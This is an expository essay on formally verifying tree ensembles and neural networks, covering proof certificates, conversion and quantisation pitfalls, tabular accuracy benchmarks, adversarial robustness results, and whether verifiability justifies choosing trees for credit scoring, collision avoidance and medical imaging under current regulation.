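A verifier can instead output a proof certificate, which a much simpler program checks. For a combination of conditions that no input can meet, such as the pattern "off, off, on", the certificate works like the multipliers in β-CROWN. If the conditions have the form $Ax \le b$, it is a list of multipliers $\lambda$ with

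$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = 0, \qquad \lambda^\top b < 0.$$

Multiplying the conditions by these numbers and adding the results gives the impossible statement that zero is at most a negative number. For "off, off, on", all three multipliers can be 1, which gives 0 ≤ −7. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing them as fractions so that the checker makes no rounding errors. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and the length of the fractions.

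A full proof contains many such certificates, one for each case the verifier has ruled out. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

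Certificates help only if the checker is reliable. Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), but researchers have since built a checker that they proved correct. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes connecting such checkers to larger systems as future work for Vehicle, a language for stating and proving properties of networks. These certificates also establish the property only for the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network's rounding errors need separate treatment.

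Certificates for tree ensembles could be simpler. A tree verifier could output a list of boxes that together cover the region, with the highest reachable leaf value of each tree in each box. The checker would only have to compare interval endpoints and add numbers. Veritas's search already produces most of this information, but none of the tree verifiers described here appears to export it as a certificate.

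### Converting and quantising the model

A mistake in copying a model can matter far more than rounding. In the date example, XGBoost gives a score of −0.179 for 20180130, while the exported tree gives +0.514. The difference of −0.693 is the same for every date once the program takes the correct branch. It equals the log-odds of the positive share of the training data (6 of 18 rows), so the export apparently omits a constant that XGBoost adds to every score. The documentation describes the two sets of results as equal after conversion to 32 bits, but every comparison it prints comes out false. A verifier that read only the exported tree would analyse a model that outputs "yes" for this date when the real one outputs "no".

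CAISAR, a platform that passes verification queries to several solvers, includes code that runs an XGBoost model before and after conversion and reports an error if the predictions differ. This check covers only the inputs it is run on. For trees, a program can also directly compare every threshold, every leaf value and the added constant. It can compare a network's weights the same way, but Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX format leaves out implementation details that affect rounding.

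Some developers deliberately change a model's numbers by quantising it, which means storing its values as small integers to save memory or to suit cheaper hardware. If a bank rounds each leaf value to the nearest 0.001, the score of a 1,000-tree ensemble can shift by up to 0.5, more than 80 times the earlier margin of 0.006. The bank therefore has to verify the quantised model itself. An advantage of quantising is that integer addition is exact in any order, as long as the total fits the format. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, use this exactness to verify neural networks by encoding the integer calculations bit for bit.

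A tree ensemble can get the same benefit without special hardware. Suppose the bank rounds every leaf value to a multiple of $2^{-16}$, about 0.000015, and the absolute values add up to less than 256. Every partial sum then fits in 24 binary digits, so ordinary 32-bit floating-point addition is exact. For 1,000 trees, rounding the leaf values shifts the exact score by at most 0.008. If the bank verifies and deploys the rounded ensemble, the verifier needs no margin for rounding error in the sum.

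## What choosing trees costs in accuracy

A bank that chooses trees because they are easier to verify may get less accurate predictions. The loss of accuracy depends on the kind of data and on the model the bank would otherwise use. For tabular data, it has grown since 2022.

### Trees and networks on tabular data

Random forests and boosted trees beat four types of neural network in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022). The comparison covered 45 datasets, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows, and tried about 400 settings per model and dataset. Trees did better regardless of how many of these settings were used for tuning.

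They also tested why trees were more accurate. When they smoothed the training labels, so that similar inputs got similar outcomes, trees became much less accurate but networks hardly changed. This suggests that real tabular data contain abrupt jumps that trees learn and networks miss. Uninformative columns also reduced the accuracy of networks more than that of trees. A tree tests one column at a time, which suits tables because each column usually means something by itself. These one-column tests also produce the boxes that make trees easy to verify, so in 2022 a bank could have a model that was both more accurate and easier to verify.

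By 2025, tree ensembles no longer consistently beat neural networks on accuracy. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating with new models. It uses 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053, with 500 to 250,000 training rows. The boosted-tree library CatBoost came first with ordinary tuning, but neural networks moved ahead when many tuned versions of each model were combined. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, the best model was TabPFNv2, which works differently from both boosted trees and conventionally trained neural networks.

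TabPFN is a large network that its developers train once, on synthetic tables. The bank gives it past applicants and their outcomes along with a new applicant, and the network predicts the new applicant's outcome without further training. The first version handled 1,000 rows, and the September 2026 version handles a million. Google's TabFM and a model called EXAONE-Tabular take the same approach.

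Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, includes these results for TabArena's 51 datasets:

| System | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | pretrained network with extra computation | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1866 | 7.0% |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme | ensemble of mixed types | 1737 | 8.8% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | ordinary network | 1474 | 14.3% |
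| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| RealMLP, tuned | ordinary network | 1401 | 15.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1382 | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1329 | 17.4% |
| XGBoost, default settings | boosted trees | 1203 | 20.1% |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and TabPFN-3.5's slightly larger lead over the best tree system means it should win about 93% of their comparisons. Elo doesn't measure the margin of those wins, so a second metric, improvability, is useful. It is the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each dataset.

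For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena measures AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If tuned CatBoost had an AUC of 0.85, its error would be 0.15, and reducing that error by 16% would raise the AUC to about 0.874. That is a modest gain, though a large lender might value it highly. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar margin on 49 classification datasets, where TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828.

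Choosing trees over ordinary networks sacrifices almost no accuracy. Tuned RealMLP is 19 Elo points ahead of tuned CatBoost, an expected win rate of 53%. With default settings, CatBoost leads by 138 points. For a bank that insists on proofs, RealMLP is a more relevant comparison than TabPFN because it is much closer to the networks that verifiers can handle.

### Where the pretrained models lose their lead

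TabArena splits its data at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. A bank instead trains on past applicants and scores future ones, who may differ. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such cases. Some datasets test a model on later data, and others on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

Pretrained models were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. They clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets. Once Purucker and colleagues accounted for the overlap between categories, only two properties predicted a poor result: more than 100,000 training rows, and test groups absent from training. Predicting later data was not a significant disadvantage in itself, but many of the datasets that required it were also very large.

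These tests came before TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs ranks first on the benchmark overall, but ordinary networks that were tuned and ensembled still outperformed it on large, grouped and later data. A lender with a million past loans therefore has less reason to expect a gain from a pretrained model than a lender with 5,000.

Purucker and colleagues disclose that several maintainers of both benchmarks work at Prior Labs, which sells these pretrained models. Their finding that the models lose on 42 datasets is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

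Results on medical data are mixed too. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, the previous version, with boosted trees on eight clinical datasets. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, with 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 led by 0.014 on diabetes data and 0.016 on heart data, but both leads are smaller than the reported uncertainty. On the other four datasets, the two models were within 0.007 of each other.

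### The accuracy of the model that can be verified

TabPFN-3.5 is a single network, although by default it averages eight predictions from differently ordered copies of the table. It has 220 million parameters, while each of the collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* has about 13,000. It is also harder to verify because, unlike a ReLU network, it isn't made of linear pieces. Its attention layers weight past applicants by a nonlinear measure of how relevant each is to the new one. A verifier could bound these weights, but the bounds would have to stay tight through many layers and for up to a million past applicants. None of the verification experiments described so far attempts this.

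Smaller versions may be possible. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, a version of TabPFN-3 with half of its 24 layers scored at most 0.003 lower on each clinical dataset. But even a much smaller pretrained network would use attention. The leader in the table, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, has a proprietary implementation, so an outside verifier has no complete description of the function it would need to check.

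AutoGluon combines models of several types. Erickson and colleagues found that such a mixture outperformed any one type of model alone, and they call the contest between trees and deep learning a false dichotomy. That seems right for accuracy, but a mixture is harder to verify than either of its parts. A MILP could in principle encode a tree ensemble and a ReLU network together, but the solver would have to search over combinations of tree leaves and ReLU states at the same time.

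The best tree systems on TabArena are also too large for most verifiers. For each setting, the benchmark trains eight models on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. If each has 500 trees, the averaged model has 4,000, and an ensemble of ten averaged models has 40,000. The largest ensembles in the sensitivity experiments with SViM had 800 trees. A tree verifier may also be unable to handle the averaged model if the program averages probabilities instead of scores. Converting a boosted model's score into a probability is not linear, so the result is no longer a plain sum of trees.

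Leaving out the final ensembling step lowers accuracy only slightly. CatBoost falls from 1394 to 1382 points on the leaderboard, which corresponds to losing about 52% of comparisons with the larger version. The leaderboard doesn't measure how much more accuracy a bank would lose by using a single boosted model of perhaps 100 shallow trees.

The bank needs to know how much accuracy it loses by requiring a proof. Suppose a pretrained model has an AUC of 0.800 on its data, a 4,000-tree ensemble 0.790, and the largest ensemble that the verifier can handle 0.782. The loss is then 0.018, not the 0.010 that a leaderboard would show. Further restrictions can add to this loss, from about half a percentage point for LOP's compression to ten points or more for the monotone constraints in the earthquake study. The bank should calculate the loss for networks in the same way, using the most accurate network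 it can verify.

A pretrained model could also help train the verifiable one. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduces a tool that converts the pretrained model into a small network or a tree ensemble to make prediction faster. The company says the conversion preserves most of the accuracy. A tree verifier could check the resulting ensemble if it is small enough. As with a pruned model, the bank would then have to deploy the copy rather than the original.

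### Images, sound and text

Trees that work directly on pixels are rarely competitive on images. Each test compares one pixel with a threshold, but a single pixel means little. If a cat moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel changes, and the tree has to learn the new position separately. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so it can recognise an ear wherever it appears. Trees do well on MNIST because the digits are centred and of similar size. The same problem affects sound, because a recording that starts a tenth of a second later has different values at every point in time.

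Developers can avoid this by using a neural network to turn the image or text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and training trees on those numbers. Purucker and colleagues did this for text columns, using an eight-billion-parameter language model to turn each entry into 32 numbers.

A tree verifier can then prove that the decision stays the same as long as none of the 32 numbers changes by more than, say, 0.05. But the proof covers only the last step of the calculation, so it doesn't show which changes to the text are safe. Replacing "always paid on time" with "usually paid on time" might change one of the numbers by 0.01 or by 0.3.

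To cover the text itself, a network verifier would first have to bound each number over all permitted versions of the text. These bounds form a box, which the tree verifier could then check. The combined proof would be sound, but it would require verifying the large network, which the bank hoped to avoid by choosing trees.

Trees don't always need a neural network to process text. For entries that average more than 50 characters, Purucker and colleagues generally got better predictions with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, than with a language model. The language model usually worked better for short entries. A proof about trees trained on word counts concerns the words themselves, as in the YouTube example from Devos and colleagues.

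### Accuracy under attack

The models that predict best on ordinary data may not be the best at withstanding deliberate changes. The attack benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues left out tree ensembles, but *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same attack on trees, ordinary networks and pretrained models. The table shows the percentage of positive cases each model classifies correctly before and after the attack. STG and RLN are ordinary networks from the earlier benchmark, and TabICL is another pretrained model.

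| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

Because the table counts only positive cases, a model that called every record positive would score 100. For the credit data, Djilani and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both classes. Before the attack, all nine models score between 24.4 (STG) and 26.1 (XGBoost), where 100 is perfect. A bank that compared only performance without an attack would see almost no difference between two models that are 42 points apart under attack.

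The attack was also weaker against trees, because only its genetic search works on them, not its gradient-based part. On the credit data, the search reduced the random forest's accuracy to 27.5%, but the forest was much more fragile than this result suggests. When Djilani and colleagues gave it records they had altered to fool VIME, one of the networks, it classified only 6.5% correctly.

STG kept at least 52.6% accuracy on the credit data against altered records from all nine models. This figure is only an upper limit on its robustness, but it shows that trees are not generally more robust on tabular data, even though their robustness is easier to verify.

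None of the studies described here certifies trees and networks on the same loan or medical records at the same distance, which would allow a firmer comparison. For images, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* reports that boosted trees reached verified accuracies of 87.5% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 76.8% on images of clothing for changes of up to 0.1, and 25.3% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. In 2019, these results were competitive with those of provably robust convolutional networks.

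Trees were competitive with networks in this comparison, even on photographs, partly because networks trained for provable robustness lose much of their ordinary accuracy. Requiring a proof of robustness can therefore narrow the accuracy gap between trees and networks. It did so on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy of both was too low to be useful. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

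## Is verifiability a reason to choose trees for high-stakes decisions?

Blockeel and colleagues count verifiability among the strengths that make trees useful for responsible AI, by which they mean AI that is fair, safe and transparent. They describe verification as "required" in sensitive fields such as healthcare and air traffic control, and they think networks are harder to verify at a realistic scale. They don't spell out why a developer should therefore choose trees. A complete argument needs five claims:

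1. The decision needs assurance about inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Developers can write the properties that matter as formulas over the model's inputs and outputs.
3. A verifier can prove these properties for a tree ensemble that is good enough to deploy, but not for a comparable network.
4. The assurance is worth more than the accuracy the developer gives up.
5. Nothing else gives the same assurance more cheaply.

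This argument is a reconstruction. Blockeel and his co-authors directly support only the claims about untested inputs and about networks. They come close to the claim about accuracy when they mention researchers who use trees to choose actions because trees are easy to verify, even if performance suffers somewhat. The claims about formulas and cheaper alternatives are additions, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

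### When testing is not enough

A bank may not need to be certain that its model follows a rule for every possible applicant. If it tests 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule for fewer than about three in 10,000. With a million applications a year, that could still mean 300 people, but the bank can hear their complaints and correct its decisions.

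Testing alone is impractical for showing that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Aviation engineers aim to keep them below about one per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Random testing is also weak evidence of safety against attackers, who search for a failing input and can reuse it once they find it.

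Statistical learning theory offers another kind of guarantee. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Applicants who follow it should provide a limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. One such limit on the gap $G$ is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

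where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how complex the model family is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. With a million examples, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error rate on new data could be up to 23 percentage points higher than in training. EASA accepts that limits of this kind are often too loose for large models. A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. With 10,000 test examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate is more than 1.2 points above the measured one.

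An error rate is an average, so even a tight limit on it doesn't rule out a disastrous output for a particular input. The case for proof is therefore strong where a single failure is intolerable or where someone is looking for inputs that cause one, and weaker for ordinary lending.

### What a formula can and can't express

One rule in US credit law is almost a formula already. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, but the system may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A strict version for a tree ensemble compares two applicants who differ only in age:

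$$a \ge 62 > a' \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(a, z) \ge f(a', z) \ \text{ for all } z,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the two ages and $z$ stands for all other features. A verifier can check this with two copies of the input, as it does for monotonicity. (The regulation fits scorecards best, because they give age its own points. A lawyer might accept a weaker condition for a model in which the effect of age depends on other features.)

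Other meanings of fairness depend on who applies. Suppose a model approves everyone who has spent at least five years in the same job, which is true of 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. A verifier can prove that sex never changes a decision, yet the approval rates differ by 15 points. The bank needs representative data rather than a proof to measure that gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on how well job tenure predicts repayment and why women have shorter tenures, and people who accept the same figures can still disagree about it.

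Wrong labels are harder to detect. Suppose the bank trains its model on the past decisions of its loan officers, who too often turned down self-employed applicants. The model learns to do the same. A verifier could still prove that the model is monotone in income, robust to small errors and insensitive to sex. Verification would reveal the bias only if someone already suspected it and wrote a rule about the self-employed.

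If the applicants change, for instance in a recession, a proof about the whole domain stays true because it never depended on who applied, but the model can become less accurate. A model that approves people with debts just below its threshold will still be monotone when twice as many of them default. Robustness proofs for the old test set also become less relevant, because new applicants may have quite different records. The bank therefore has to monitor defaults even if it has a proof.

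Narrow proofs are still useful. The age rule is a legal duty in its own right, and a bank that can prove compliance doesn't have to worry about breaking it. But the verifiability argument for trees covers only the requirements that someone has managed to specify.

### Certificates and counterexamples

A model that approves every applicant is monotone in income, insensitive to sex and perfectly robust. A certificate listing these three properties would look impressive, and a manager who saw the word "verified" might cut back on monitoring.

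The US National Academies, writing about software in general, warn that a formal model may fail to capture the hardware or environment in which a program runs. They still call formal methods a "qualitative leap in assurance" over standard approaches. One benefit they list is replacing vague English descriptions with precise definitions, which a bank gains as soon as it writes its rules down, before it proves anything. To limit false confidence, a certificate should state the exact formula, the input region, the model version and the arithmetic it assumes, and it should lapse when the bank retrains the model.

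Counterexamples carry less risk of false confidence, since anyone can run the model and see the failure. EASA suggests using MILP solvers to search for inputs that fool a model, then adding them to the training data and retraining. This can help a developer even if the verifier never reaches a proof. Blockeel and his co-authors also note that such a search is close to finding a counterfactual explanation, which tells a refused loan applicant what they could have done differently. The bank only has to restrict the search to changes that a person could make. The advice can go out of date, though, because a retrained model may refuse someone who followed it.

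The value of counterexamples is a weak reason to prefer trees. Gradient-based attacks quickly find counterexamples in neural networks without a verifier. Trees have no useful gradients, so their developers depend more on a verifier to find them.

### Verifiable is not the same as verified

An ensemble can be easy to verify and still fail. Blockeel and his co-authors state that decision tree ensembles are not robust, because each tree tests only a few features on the way to a leaf, and different trees may test features that normally move together, such as income and tax paid. When an applicant overstates their income but not their tax, the trees that test income put them in a better leaf, while those that test tax put them in the same leaf as before. An attacker can exploit this to pick a favourable branch in many trees at once.

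A bank that finds a failure when verifying a tree ensemble still has to fix it, for instance with robust training or monotone constraints, and may lose accuracy. The case for trees therefore depends on finding an ensemble that passes verification, and easy checking only speeds up that search.

The evidence that networks are harder to verify at scale than tree ensembles is also weaker than the claim's wide acceptance suggests. Blockeel and his co-authors say only that this "seems" to be so, and they cite a survey of network verification rather than a direct comparison. Two of them also have some stake in the answer, since Veritas comes from their department. The later policy experiments support the claim, but only for small models.

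### How much accuracy the assurance is worth

Suppose the verified model prevents $V$ violations a year, each with a cost of $c_V$, but makes $E$ more ordinary mistakes, each with a cost of $c_E$. The trade is worthwhile if

$$V c_V > E c_E.$$

Suppose a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year, and the verified model is wrong half a percentage point more often than the unverified one. That is 500 extra mistakes a year. If the unverified model would break the age rule for 20 applicants a year, the verified model is the better choice only if each violation costs the bank more than 25 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That is possible, since a mistaken refusal costs the bank some interest, while a pattern of unlawful refusals can lead to a lawsuit.

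However, the bank rarely knows $V$. If it could measure the number of violations by testing, it would have less need for a proof. When tests find none, the true number may well be zero, and a proof is then insurance against violations that may not exist. That insurance can be worthwhile, but not if the bank has to give up too much for it.

Whether verifiability is a reason to choose trees depends largely on the alternative. On tabular data, trees lose almost no accuracy compared with ordinary networks, so even a modest assurance is worth having. They lose more accuracy compared with the best pretrained models on small tables, or with any good network on images.

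### Cheaper ways to get the same guarantee

A single decision tree is the simplest alternative. A tree with 64 leaves has only 2,016 pairs to compare, so a program can check monotonicity or the age rule almost instantly. Single trees are usually less accurate than ensembles, but newer training methods can narrow the gap by searching for the best tree of a given size instead of choosing one split at a time.

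An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_d(x_d).$$

In an additive model, which sums one function per feature, changing income alone affects only the income function. The model is monotone in income exactly when that function never falls. With 30 features and 256 steps per function, a program can check every feature with 7,650 comparisons. A boosted ensemble of one-split trees is an additive model, so a bank can use XGBoost and still run these checks. However, deciding whether one feature can flip a decision remains NP-hard. Models that include functions of two features are also harder to check, as Kumar found with the earthquake data.

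A network with non-negative weights is monotone by construction, but if it uses ReLUs, its score is also a convex function of the inputs. This means each extra euro of income must count for at least as much as the one before it, which is implausible for credit scoring. Networks that take minimums as well as maximums avoid this problem.

The most flexible alternative is a wrapper, a short program that adjusts the model's output when it runs. To guarantee monotonicity in income, the wrapper can replace the score with

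$$g(\text{income}, z) = \max_{t \le \text{income}} f(t, z).$$

A higher income only adds candidates to this maximum, so $g$ can never fall as income rises, for any $f$. A tree ensemble's score changes only at thresholds, so the wrapper needs at most 201 evaluations for an ensemble with 200 thresholds on income.

In the five-leaf loan tree from the first section, an applicant with a debt of 11 scores +2 with an income below 40, −1 from 40 to below 60, and +3 at 60 or above. The wrapper raises the middle score to +2, so the bank approves all three. A wrapper that took the minimum over all higher incomes would lower the first score to −1 and refuse anyone with an income below 60. Both versions are monotone, so the bank has to decide whether it would rather approve too many applicants or refuse too many.

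The age rule takes even less work to enforce. For an applicant aged 62 or over, the wrapper computes the score at the applicant's own age and at every age from 18 to 61, and uses the highest. This takes 45 evaluations and works for any model, including a large pretrained network that no verifier can handle. The bank then only has to check that the wrapper is correct.

This seriously weakens the argument for trees, because a bank could use a wrapper to enforce many of the global rules it would want to prove. Verification still shows whether the model ever breaks a rule, and therefore whether the bank needs a wrapper. When several rules apply, a wrapper for one may break another, so the bank has to check the combination. A wrapper also can't make a useful model robust everywhere, since the decision has to change somewhere. Randomised smoothing comes closest, but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

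Human review is a poor substitute for any of these. A loan officer can examine unusual cases but can't compare each of 100,000 applicants with every hypothetical applicant whose data differ slightly. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Reviewers are more useful when a verifier selects the borderline cases for them.

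### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) makes a better-known argument that also favours alternatives to neural networks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019. She objects to training a model that nobody can understand and then adding a second method to explain it, because the explanation can differ from what the model computes. She would instead use models that people can follow directly. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

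*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary. Rudin and Carlson doubt that it ever is. They cite a bad mistake from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Keeping such a model secret would also prevent a verifier from checking it.

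Rudin's argument doesn't support using an ensemble just because it can be verified, since a program can verify a model of 800 trees that no person could read. Blockeel and his co-authors distinguish between understanding the whole model, aspects of it such as which features matter, a single prediction, and the reasoning process behind a prediction. They consider random forests highly interpretable only with respect to aspects of the model and the reasoning process. On Rudin's view, a bank should first look for a single tree or an additive model of similar accuracy, and such a model would also be easier to verify.

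Reading a model and verifying it protect against different mistakes. A reader may notice that the model relies on a feature it shouldn't use, even if nobody thought to write a rule against it, which a verifier can't do. But reading isn't reliable. Even though the loan tree has only five leaves, a careful reader could miss that it refuses some applicants because they earn more.

Critics have questioned whether interpretable models are necessary and whether they help the people who use them. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanisms doctors don't understand, because trials show that they work. On this view, a hospital should ask for evidence that a model is accurate and reliable rather than for a model its doctors can follow. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which people used a model to estimate apartment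 prices. Participants who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. That result counts against relying on people to inspect models and in favour of automatic checks. London's argument counts against relying on either, because trials measure what happens to patients, and neither a readable model nor a proof can show that.

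### A bank's credit model

The argument for trees is strongest in credit, where the data are tabular, ensembles are about as accurate as ordinary networks, and some of the rules translate into formulas. It is weakened by the fact that constraints, additive models and wrappers can guarantee many of the same rules with less effort. Verifiability gives a bank a fairly good reason to prefer an ensemble to a large pretrained network if the bank needs proven error margins for individual applicants. It gives little reason to prefer an ensemble to an additive model of equal accuracy.

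European law doesn't settle the choice. The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backup systems or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention formal proof or specify how to measure robustness, but the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

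A proof could serve as evidence of appropriate robustness, but so could a good set of tests. Banks also have time to decide, since the article will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, in 2011. It describes how banks should validate a model by reviewing its design, monitoring its use and comparing its predictions with outcomes. It also recommends trying extreme inputs, but it doesn't call for formal proof. Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A proof of monotonicity doesn't supply these reasons, which is another point in favour of models that people can read.

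### Collision avoidance

A system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft is one of the most safety-critical examples in the field, so proof matters more there. But trees have less of an advantage, because a verifier can also handle the neural networks in this example. The collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* are small, with only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks in 2017.

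The geometry doesn't favour trees either. Suppose the system should warn the pilot whenever the other aircraft is less than 30 seconds away. The boundary is then

$$\text{distance} = 30 \cdot \text{closing speed},$$

which is a slanted line. A tree that tests distance and speed separately can only approximate it with a staircase. With 20 equal steps for speeds from 0 to 400 metres per second, each step is 600 metres high, so a tree that never warns too late may warn up to 600 metres too early. Reducing this to 60 metres takes 200 steps. The developer can avoid the staircase by adding the time to contact as a feature, but the verifier then has to know how that feature depends on distance and speed.

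Aviation guidance comes closer to recommending formal methods than the AI Act does. In Issue 02, EASA describes them as promising for checking robustness in adverse conditions, although the available methods seem limited to local evaluations. EASA uses stronger wording for the step from the trained model to the version that runs on the aircraft, where it expects that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, will be necessary to show that conversion and optimisation have preserved the model's properties. Formal methods are only an example here, and elsewhere EASA also mentions running both versions on the same test data and comparing the results. In guidance like this, "verification" often means testing against requirements, so a duty to verify a model doesn't necessarily require a formal proof.

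Trees could have an advantage in this last step because two copies of an ensemble are easy to compare. Issue 02 also allows a developer to choose a simpler model if it performs well enough, on the grounds that simple models are easier to train and explain and may work better on new data.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a real aviation component, a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. It demonstrated checks of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools need further development before they scale.

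A proof for a limited range of speeds and distances applies only while the aircraft stays within that range. EASA therefore expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the declared operating conditions. Defining those conditions is also a research problem, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops a method for doing so and uses it to describe an airborne collision-avoidance system in finer detail than earlier work.

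The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until August on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation. In its September paper, EASA states that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, a principle that allows formal proof but does not require it.

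ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification for safety-critical software, according to the catalogue entry for a draft standard on testing AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). This recommendation doesn't remove the need for a neural network in a car that detects pedestrians with a camera. A tree ensemble could at most decide when to brake, using the distances and speeds that the network estimates.

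### A medical image classifier

For medical images, the argument fails for two reasons. First, nobody can write the most important property as a formula. A hospital wants the classifier to detect every tumour, but anyone who could state exactly which combinations of pixels show a tumour wouldn't need to train a classifier. Developers can write down only much narrower properties, for example that the result shouldn't change when the whole image becomes slightly brighter.

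The second is accuracy, since trees that work directly on pixels rarely match neural networks. Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 people who have cancer. If a verified tree model detects 85% of the cancers and an unverified network detects 90%, the trees will miss 50 more. A proof that small changes in brightness don't change the tree model's prediction is very unlikely to prevent that many misses.

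Mixed designs can recover some of the benefits. Blockeel and his co-authors mention neural prototype trees, which combine a convolutional network with a decision tree. The network measures how closely parts of an image resemble learned examples, and the tree classifies the image from these measurements. A doctor can follow the tree's decision, but as with trees trained on embeddings, a proof about the tree covers only this last step. If the network fails to detect a shadow on the lung, the diagnosis can be wrong even though the proof holds.

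No rule discussed here requires a hospital or manufacturer to accept that loss of accuracy in return for a proof. Article 15 of the AI Act, with the same requirement of appropriate robustness, applies from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, which include medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software, but they can do this by testing. When Blockeel and his co-authors call verification "required" in healthcare, this is therefore best read as a claim about what safety requires. For image classifiers, a clinical trial that counts missed cancers meets that requirement better than any proof now available.
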